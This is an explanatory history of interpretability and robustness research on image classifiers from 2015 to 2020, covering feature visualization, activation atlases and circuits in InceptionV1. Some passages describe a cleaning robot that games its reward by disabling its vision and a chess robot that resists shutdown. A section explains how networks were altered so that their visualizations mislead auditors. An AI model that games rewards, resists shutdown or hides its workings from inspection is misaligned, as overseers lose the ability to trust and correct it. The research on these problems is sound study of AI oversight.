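# Image classifiers in early AI safety research: interpretability and robustness, 2015–2020

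## Image classifiers and AI safety research in 2015–2020

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a label, such as "Siberian husky", or a probability for each label on a fixed list. Between 2015 and 2020, some researchers concerned with long-term AI safety studied these models. In their interpretability work they tried to establish what a trained vision network computes internally, and in their robustness work they tried to stop such networks from failing on hostile or unusual inputs. During the same years, other safety researchers studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions that earn reward in an environment.

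In this period, "safety" mostly meant preventing accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that can emerge from a poorly designed AI system. The paper covers both classifiers and agents, and is one of the clearest statements of what safety researchers at the large laboratories thought they could usefully test.

### ImageNet

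Many of the classifiers in this history were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs organized by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories as of August 2014. The relevant version here is the fixed subset that organizers chose for an annual competition. It has 1,000 non-overlapping categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

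The organizers found candidate pictures by querying search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the intended category. Harder categories needed more votes, so five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

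The choice of categories affected later research. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, and the list has contained 120 breeds since then. In *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced "circuits" to a wide audience, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many dog-related neurons in a network trained on these labels.

The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the model's five best guesses. In 2012 a convolutional network achieved 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) welcomed that result in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, but complained that there was still little insight into how such models worked, so their designers had to proceed by trial and error.

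### From pixels to label probabilities

Researchers did most of the circuits work on InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They built it for the 2014 competition under the name GoogLeNet and won with a top-5 error of 6.67%, combining the predictions of seven networks on 144 crops of each image. Interpretability researchers later studied a single network, which had an error of 10.07% when given one crop per image.

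The input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through 22 layers that contain weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. In the first layer of InceptionV1 each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colors and so has 147 weights. At every position the network multiplies the 147 values under the filter by the matching weights and adds up the products together with a constant, *b*. It then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero:

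output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄₇x₁₄₇ + b)

The filter uses the same weights at every position. It moves two pixels at a time, so its output is a 112 by 112 map of where its pattern occurs in the image. The layer has 64 filters, so it has 64 maps, called channels. In interpretability work on these networks, "neuron" usually means one channel across all positions, so a neuron that responds to vertical edges is the same neuron in the corner of the image as in the middle.

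Later layers repeat the operation on the channels of the layer before. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. If a weight is positive, activity of the earlier neuron at that relative position excites the later neuron; if it is negative, the activity inhibits it. Between some layers, pooling steps keep only the largest value in each small neighborhood and halve the grid's width and height. Later layers therefore represent position less precisely but have a greater variety of features, as the network goes from 112 × 112 positions with 64 channels to 7 × 7 positions with 1,024.

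InceptionV1 is named after the nine modules in the middle and upper part of the network. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling step in parallel, then stacks the results. In the second module, which circuits researchers call mixed3b, the four branches supply 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, or 480 in total. A 5×5 filter over the 256 channels that enter this module would need 6,400 weights, so a 1×1 convolution first compresses them to 32 channels, which reduces the filter to 800 weights.

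At the top, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over the remaining grid, and a last layer turns the averages into 1,000 scores, one per label. The softmax function converts the scores *S* into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(S_k)

With three labels and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities always sum to one, a classifier with this final step assigns all of the probability to its labels, even when the picture shows something that none of them describes.

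### Gradients with respect to weights and to pixels

Training starts from weights that produce useless labels and improves the weights step by step. For each training image, the program computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The gradient with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The backpropagation algorithm computes this rate for every weight in one sweep from the output back toward the input, and gradient descent then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Szegedy and colleagues estimated that a few high-end graphics processors could train GoogLeNet in under a week.

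The same sweep can continue one step further, to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, held the weights of a trained network fixed and computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. They explained the idea with a classifier simple enough to read directly. If the score for class *c* is a weighted sum of pixel values,

S_c(I) = w · I + b,

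then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear. Near a particular image I₀, though, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives ∂S_c/∂I at I₀. A pixel with a large derivative is one where a small change moves the score a lot.

Simonyan and colleagues used these derivatives to draw "saliency maps" that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a label. Combined with color-based segmentation, the maps located objects with a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 competition, although the network was trained without location information. The winner, which was trained on locations, had an error of 29.9%. The three researchers also used the gradient to generate images typical of a class. They started from a blank input and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the class score, with a penalty on extreme values.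 They raised the score rather than the softmax probability because the probability of "goose" can also rise when the scores of other labels fall.

Much of the interpretability and robustness work on classifiers grew from adjusting an image's pixels to change a network's response. Adjusting the pixels to excite a chosen neuron produces a feature visualization, a picture of what the neuron responds to. Adjusting a real photograph to increase the network's error can produce an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network label a whole set of assorted photographs "ostrich".

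### Classifiers and agents

An image classifier learns from a fixed dataset that its designers collect before training starts, and the label it gives one image does not affect which image comes next. A reinforcement learning agent instead acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated room or a factory floor. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment changes in response and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts how the agent picks actions so that total reward increases. Because each action influences what the agent observes next, the agent partly generates its own training data, and it has to try unfamiliar actions to learn how much reward they produce.

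Some of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) apply only to systems that act on their surroundings, which an image classifier does not do. Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary cleaning robot as an example. If its reward depends on finding no mess in the office, the robot might disable its own vision. It might also knock over a vase that stands on its shortest route, or experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

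Robustness to distributional shift, the last of the five, also applies to classifiers. The problem arises when a model trained on data from one distribution, p₀, is used on data from another, p*. Amodei and colleagues wanted the model to often perform well on p* and to recognize when it is performing badly. A medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence fails on both counts, and nobody will think to review the case. They expected worse from agents, which could act on their mistakes. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that a region is short of electricity and overload the grid. They saw relatively little potential for harm in systems that only make recommendations to people.

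The wish to run experiments was therefore a stronger reason to study classifiers than any danger they posed. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced *Concrete Problems*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI risk hypothetical and speculative, and argued that researchers had to ground their concerns in real machine learning. That required neural networks good enough to be worth examining, and two kinds were available. Reinforcement learning had recently produced systems that played video games and Go, and supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples, had produced accurate image classifiers. Classifiers are easier to study under fixed conditions, because the same weights and the same image give the same output every time and no environment has to run. Interpretability researchers mostly chose classifiers. Amodei's later essay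 *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes 2014 to 2020 as the early era of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's internal computation piece by piece, and says that it focused on vision models.

### The utility-maximizer framing

Much writing about AI risk started from a different picture of what an AI system is. The utility-maximizer framing is the habit of describing advanced AI as an agent that picks whatever action best serves a fixed goal. The vocabulary comes from economics. A utility function *U* assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for more desirable ones. An agent that maximizes expected utility considers each available action *a*, weights the utility of every outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and takes the action with the highest total:

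choose the *a* that maximizes Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, applied this to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome under its utility function, and Omohundro concluded that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist it. Omohundro meant the argument to apply whether the system ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In a January 2019 post titled *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah recalled a "pervasive assumption" in the writing on AI risk that any superintelligent agent must be maximizing some utility function over the long-term future. Shah added that writers often left the assumption unstated, which made it hard to question.

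A reinforcement learning agent fits this description fairly well, with reward in place of utility, but an image classifier fits it poorly. Training minimizes a loss, but the trained network only maps pixels to probabilities and does not compare possible outputs by their consequences in the world.

If the people who did sustained work on image classifiers between 2015 and 2020 were pursuing long-term safety, their work is evidence that the utility-maximizer framing was not the only influence on what AI safety researchers studied. The evidence is much weaker if they had other reasons for doing it.

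### Timeline, 2013–2020

Accounts of this research usually start with the first report of adversarial examples, which researchers still attribute to Szegedy and Zaremba's group. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, credits them with it.

- December 2013: Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, adversarial examples; Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, input gradients for ImageNet classifiers.
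- September 2014: Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, InceptionV1.
- December 2014: Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).
- June 2015: Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, DeepDream.
- June 2016: Amodei, Olah and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- June 2017: Madry and colleagues, adversarial training against a strong attack.
- November 2017: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, *Feature Visualization*.
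- 2018: Olah, first attempts to explain neurons from their weights.
- 2019: Olah, keynote on circuits at the VISxAI workshop.
- 10 March 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, *Zoom In*.

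## How feature visualization works

To make a feature visualization, a program starts with an image of random noise and computes the gradient of a chosen neuron's activation with respect to every pixel. It changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process on the new image. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the noise may become a pattern of curves, fur or eyes, which researchers take as evidence of what the neuron responds to.

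If *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on image *x*, the program searches for the image that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

*R* is a penalty that is large for images the researcher wants to avoid, such as static, and the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each step replaces *x* with x + η∇(a(x) − λR(x)), where η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient quickly, so most of the research on the method concerned the choice of *R* or alternatives to a penalty.

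### A linear neuron

Suppose a neuron simply computes a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w · x. Doubling every pixel value doubles the activation, so no best image exists until the researcher limits the size of *x*. If the length ‖x‖ must equal ρ, then

w · x = ‖w‖ ρ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between *w* and *x*. The activation is largest when θ is zero, which gives x* = ρw/‖w‖. The best image is proportional to the weights. With two pixels, w = (3, 4) and ρ = 1, it is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is 5, whereas the image (1, 0) has the same length and an activation of only 3. A penalty R(x) = ‖x‖² leads to the same picture at a different contrast, because the gradient w − 2λx is zero at x = w/(2λ).

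The optimization is unnecessary for a neuron like this, because its weights are already a picture. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted an equivalent picture for neurons in deeper layers, whose weights apply to the outputs of other neurons. They maximized a neuron's activation by gradient ascent, rescaling the image to a fixed length after every step. Their networks were small, with inputs of 28 by 28 pixels for handwritten digits and 12 by 12 for patches of natural images. Most of the nine random starting images they tried led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer neuron is a complicated function that could have had many separate peaks.

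Erhan and colleagues had also considered the simpler method of looking up the training images that activate a neuron most, but they did not know how many images to keep and could not easily tell which part of each image mattered. Later researchers used this method as a baseline, and it did better than most of them expected.

### High-frequency noise

Plain gradient ascent on large networks trained on photographs produces mostly high-frequency noise, meaning pixel values that alternate sharply over short distances. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed that this happens even with a carefully tuned step size. If the program runs long enough, some of what the neuron normally detects also appears, but the noise still dominates.

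Maximizing *a*(*x*) does not require an image to resemble a photograph. A limit on length rules out extreme pixel values but permits static, and training has shaped the network's responses only to photographs. The architecture also contributes to the noise, because pooling steps, and convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time, pass more of the gradient to some pixels than to others, creating a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The three researchers thought this pattern was an important part of the explanation but did not claim to understand the noise fully. They also considered the noise closely related to adversarial examples, since in both cases optimization activates neurons in ways that real images do not.

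### DeepDream

In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described having the same problem when they tried to turn noise into an image of a banana. They addressed it by requiring the image to have some of the statistics of natural images, such as correlation between neighboring pixels. The resulting pictures could reveal faults in what a network had learned. Images optimized for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

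The post became famous for a variant that starts from an ordinary photograph and maximizes the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, Σa². The gradient of each term is 2a∇a, so the neurons that already respond most strongly to the picture have the most influence on how it changes. If part of a cloud slightly activates bird-related neurons, the first step makes that part look a little more like a bird, which activates those neurons more strongly, and after many steps a detailed bird appears. Lower layers produce strokes and ornaments, and higher layers produce whole objects. The network in the post had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so animals appeared throughout the images it produced.

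Google released the code under the name DeepDream. In a later Google post, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and Satyanarayan recalled that DeepDream grew into a small art movement while they kept working on the original question of how the networks work. Other researchers were also improving the pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new penalties that worked better together, and came with software that showed a network's activations changing in response to live webcam video.

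### Remedies in "Feature Visualization"

By 2017 there were many competing methods. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged them by how strongly each one constrains the image. The methods range from unconstrained optimization, which yields noise, to a search through real photographs, which look natural but contain much that is irrelevant to the neuron.

Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. One choice of *R*, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so an image full of static incurs a larger penalty than a smooth one. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, because edges are abrupt changes between neighboring pixels too. Blurring with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges, reduces this damage somewhat.

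With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so it in effect maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions. A pattern of alternating pixels that works only in one exact alignment with the network's filters loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, but a curve or an eye does not. For most pictures in the article, the program ran 2,560 steps, and at each one it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

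The largest technical contribution of the article was a change of coordinates. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the strengths of the waves of different frequencies that add up to the image, known as its Fourier coefficients. It scales them so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical photographs. If *B* is the matrix that turns these coordinates *z* into pixels, so that x = Bz, then a gradient step on *z* changes the image by

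ηBBᵀ∇a(x)

instead of η∇a(x). Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so *B* stretches those directions and the image changes faster in its broad shapes than in its fine detail. The method treats color similarly, by removing the correlations between red, green and blue that the researchers measured in the training set. None of this moves the peaks of *a*(*x*), but it can affect which peak the program reaches. The three researchers could not settle whether the new coordinates merely speed up the search or also act as a constraint.

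Some groups trained a second network to generate realistic images, then searched only among its outputs. The results look the most like photographs, but a viewer cannot easily tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

A diversity term addresses a separate problem. One optimized image may show only one of the things that activate a neuron, so the program optimizes several images together and rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a table of how strongly pairs of channels *i* and *j* respond in the same places *p*,

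G_ij = Σₚ h_i(p) h_j(p),

which is a common summary of texture and style. It then subtracts the cosine similarity between the tables of every pair of images from the objective. In one case, the single optimized image for a neuron suggested the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, and so pointed to fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and color. Another neuron's set contained cats, foxes and cars, an early example of a polysemantic neuron.

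Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimized images to dataset examples because optimization separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs that activate a dog-eye neuron nearly always show the rest of the dog's face too, while an optimized image should show only the eye. Critics later tested this argument in experiments with people.

### The Building Blocks of Interpretability

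A feature visualization describes a neuron in general but does not explain why a network gave a particular photograph its label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), the *Distill* article that the Google post accompanied, combined visualizations with other techniques to trace how InceptionV1 processed individual photographs.

The activations of one layer form a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and one for channel. Each position has a list of several hundred activations, which mean little by themselves. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) puts each channel's feature visualization next to its activation, sorts the list by activation size, and calls the result a semantic dictionary. For a position on a Labrador's head, the top entries might be pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The paper uses pictures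 instead of words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear neurons, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

The second step was attribution, an estimate of how much each activation contributed to a label. They multiplied the activation *h* by the rate at which the label's score changes with it:

attribution = h · ∂S_c/∂h

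If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 2, and the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.3 for each unit of that activation, the neuron's attribution is 0.6. Adding the attributions of all channels at one position shows how much that part of the photograph contributed to the score, but not which features mattered there. Adding one channel's attributions over all positions shows how much that feature contributed, but not where in the photograph it mattered.

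Keeping every neuron separate would mean looking at tens of thousands of numbers, so the third step compressed the block of activations with non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates the activations, written as a table *A* of positions by channels, by a product *PQ* of two much smaller tables without negative entries. The factorization produces a handful of groups that can summarize a layer. Each group has a map of where it is active and a mixture of channels that tend to be active together. The groups apply to only one photograph, so a new photograph needs a new factorization.

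Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues discussed whether to trust these displays. Other researchers had recently shown that many attribution methods were unreliable. Olah and colleagues replied that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded because the relation between such layers is almost linear, and that in their experience attribution to high-level features was more consistent than attribution to pixels. For safety, they suggested that people who train a model on human feedback could judge its internal reasons as well as its outputs, and so correct a model that makes the right decision for the wrong reason. They warned that such training might instead produce a model that behaves badly even though its displays look right.

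### Activation atlases

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) extended the approach from single photographs to a whole layer. They argued that single neurons were a poor guide to a layer because the network rarely uses one neuron alone. They compared neurons to letters, and the combinations that occur in practice to words.

An atlas takes five steps to make:

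1. Run one million training images through InceptionV1 and record the activations of one layer at one random position in each image. This gives a million lists of, for example, 512 numbers.
2. Lay the lists out on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the lists in each cell.
4. Use feature visualization to make an image that produces each average.
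5. Compute attributions, to label each cell with the class it most supports.

In the atlas of a middle layer, one region shows animal heads, followed by fur and backs, then legs on various kinds of ground, and then beaches and open water. Sand and water are separate in this layer, and both support the label "sandbar". A single cell in a later layer combines them.

Carter and colleagues then used atlases to predict mistakes. They arranged the cells by how much more each supported one of two similar classes than the other. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", a cell on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. Apparently the same detector responded to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should make the network label it a shark, and it did. When they enlarged the ball, the label changed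 to "baseball". A shiny, metallic cell that mainly supported "steam locomotive" also helped distinguish "scuba diver" from "snorkel", and Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive features to recognize air tanks.

To test how often such predictions hold, the researchers pasted sets of ten patches into 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The label changed to the intended class in about two in five images, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tested a patch of random noise as a control, in case the patches worked only by covering the object. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reported a success rate of 45% for a patch of noodles, which changes the label from frying pan to wok, and up to 93% for other hand-designed patches.

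These experiments are among the better evidence that the visualizations convey something true, because they tested predictions about behavior that could have proved wrong. The evidence is still selective, since Carter and colleagues tested only one model and acknowledged that not every comparison of classes revealed a usable patch. An automated search finds far more effective patches, but an atlas added an explanation, in terms a person could follow, of why a patch should work.

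### Tests with people

By 2020 many papers relied on feature visualizations, but nobody had measured whether they helped people predict what a neuron would do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test, on InceptionV1, with 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. On each trial a participant studied reference images that activated one channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

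Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images as references. With photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. When each participant saw only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This partly answers the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is.

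One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answered that a test should measure how a network behaves on natural inputs, because that is what people want to know. They acknowledged that they had made the task as easy as possible by taking test photographs from the extreme ends of each channel's range, and that the results may not hold for photographs that differ less.

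The design also barely tested the supposed strength of optimized images, which is that they separate the cause of a response from its usual surroundings. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a different part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square of gray-brown or a similar averaged color. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel responded to a dog's eye would reject the copy with the eye covered.

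| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67–68% |
| Photographs, mixtures or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The study had 323 crowdworkers. All kinds of reference images helped a little, and the optimized ones had no significant advantage. A rule that ignored the references and always kept the main object visible scored 63%. The result counts against the causal claim, although the test may not be very sensitive. Even the two researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so there was little room for a better explanation to raise scores. Covering a small feature with a large square is also a crude way to remove it.

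Researchers had tuned the method on InceptionV1, so other networks might have given different results. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easier, two-photograph task on nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Photographs were more helpful than optimized images for every model compared, including one trained to resist adversarial examples. Optimized images did improve substantially for that model, which fits the view that the noise and adversarial examples have a common source. None of the newer and larger models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Zimmermann and Brendel worked on all three studies, so these are not independent replications, but the first finding has now held across many architectures and several hundred units.

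These experiments tested only one use of visualizations, predicting which photograph excites a channel. None measured how combinations of neurons affect labels, the comparison that led to the baseball patch. The experiments do weaken the case for showing optimized images alone, and *Feature Visualization* had itself checked its interpretations against photographs.

### Networks altered to mislead

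Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether someone could hide what a neuron does from a person who relies on visualizations. They exploited how different the images in an optimization run, from the initial noise to the final picture, look from photographs. They built a small classifier that told the two apart with 99.49% accuracy.

They put this classifier inside InceptionV1, together with two gates. When the input is a photograph, the classifier shuts the gate from a decoy unit, and the visible neuron passes on the original neuron's response. When the input comes from an optimization run, the classifier shuts the other gate, and the visible neuron passes on the decoy's response. Gradient ascent then produces an image that strongly activates the decoy. The researchers chose the *Mona Lisa* for one demonstration. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell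 only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second method needed no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the level photographs reach. In a different network, ResNet-50, these filters made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

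Both attacks require someone to modify the network. They are a serious problem for an outside auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide, but not for researchers who study a model they trained themselves. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that a similar mismatch might arise without a dishonest developer if training rewarded a model for how its visualizations looked.

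Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. In every layer, they compared the activations from photographs of each class with those from the image optimized for that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, photographs of crocodiles were about as similar to the optimized crocodile image as to photographs of flowers or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. They inferred that the network processes optimized images along largely different paths from photographs. However, the measure compares the ranking of all units in a layer, so it could miss a small set of relevant neurons that both kinds of image activate.

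They also found that some units in standard ResNet networks never respond to any ImageNet training image, yet their visualizations look as meaningful as those of other units. InceptionV1 has almost none of these silent units, but they support the general point that a neuron's role depends on what later layers do with its output, which a visualization doesn't show. Attribution and the study of circuits try to supply this information by examining the connections between neurons.

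The last part of Geirhos and colleagues' argument is a proof that visualizations alone cannot reliably predict a network's behavior without strong assumptions about the function it computes. If a neuron is known to be linear, with a(x) = w · x, the best image of a given length and its activation together determine *w*, and therefore the response to every other image. If nothing else is known about a network, the location of one peak leaves its responses elsewhere almost entirely open. Geirhos and colleagues did not dismiss the method, and suggested designing networks with enough structure, such as more nearly linear paths, for the peak to be informative.

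## Circuits in a vision network

A feature visualization suggests what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes that response or what later layers do with it. Both depend on the weights, but a connection of strength 0.3 between two channels means little without knowing what the channels detect. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 conference talk, Olah compared the problem to reading a program that has variables such as "is_curve" and "is_dog" but question marks in place of their definitions. Recovering the definitions requires understanding the neurons first, then the weights that connect them.

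A small team at OpenAI took both steps for parts of InceptionV1 and presented the results in *Zoom In* in March 2020.

### Three claims

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the basic units of a network, and each corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest direction is a single neuron.
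2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, often with fewer than a dozen features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The team called this universality.

The team labeled all three claims speculative. They were following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong. The team thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong in the same way.

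The claim about features was controversial. Some researchers took meaningful neurons for granted, while others thought that image classifiers relied mainly on texture or on patterns that people cannot see. Olah and colleagues supported the claim with case studies and reported that thousands of hours of examining neurons had convinced them that the typical neuron is understandable. One case study covered high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. The team had not expected these neurons and was puzzled by them at first, so their interpretation is less likely to be wishful thinking than it would be for a feature they had set out to find.

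The essay gives three worked examples of circuits: curves, dog heads and cars. The team had seen only a few simple features recur in several networks, and they called this evidence for universality anecdotal.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

The best-studied case is a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b, the second of InceptionV1's nine modules. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The team chose curve detectors because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepted, and ear or face detectors, which many people doubted. They are also close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

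Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Images optimized to excite the neurons reliably show curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted curves.
3. Computer-drawn curves have the expected effect over a range of orientations, radii and backgrounds. Straight lines and sharp corners do not excite the neurons strongly.
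4. When a researcher rotates a photograph that excites one neuron, its response fades and that of the neuron for the next orientation rises.
5. The weights leading into the neurons form a readable procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, for which curves are useful evidence.
7. A person who understands the procedure can write new weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behave much like the originals.

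The list is useful because its items have different weaknesses. Many of the photographs that most activate one of these neurons, 3b:379, show clocks, so photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks. Drawn curves avoid that confusion because they contain no clocks. Optimized images also avoid it, although the later experiments with crowdworkers give reason to trust such images less than the team did in 2020 as a guide to what causes a neuron to activate.

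Together, the arguments strongly support the claim that curves excite these neurons, but they are less decisive on whether anything else does. In a follow-up study, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how much each had excited 3b:379. Nearly all the images that strongly activated the neuron contained curves, but strong activations are rare, and many images that activated it weakly seemed to contain no curve. To judge how much the weak activations mattered, the team weighted each activation by its size, so that one activation of 500 counted as much as ten of 50. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team thought much of the rest came from faint curves that the researcher had missed, and attribution images did reveal some. The 55% is therefore probably an underestimate, though by an unknown amount.

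The drawings also showed that barely visible changes to a curve's angle or radius could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. Even a neuron with a clear meaning can be fragile, which matters for adversarial examples.

The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. In response to the worry about how long this took, they said that they had grasped the basics at first sight and that most neurons don't need such detailed study. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. The five early layers contain a little over 1,000 neurons, so by this estimate the team understood only about a quarter of the rest. Curve detectors are in the early layers, where the method worked best, so success with them is weak evidence about the later layers,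 where the network distinguishes dog breeds.

### Reading a grid of weights

The fifth argument is the new one, because it uses the weights. Curve detectors in mixed3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous module. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early detector to each later one. The following grid is invented but has the form the team found. It connects an early detector for small arches to a later one for larger arches.

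| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights themselves form an arch. Suppose an image contains a large arch in exactly that place. The early detector responds at each point where a piece of the arch resembles its own small curve: say, with an activity of 1 at the three top positions and 0.5 at the two shoulders, where the line is steeper. The contribution to the later neuron is

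2 + 3 + 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 9.

A straight horizontal line through row 2 might excite the early detector by only 0.2 at each position, which contributes 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. If the arch sits one row lower, its top falls on the negative weights and the contribution is −3. The network still detects the lower arch because it applies the same grid at every position, so the same later neuron responds one row further down.

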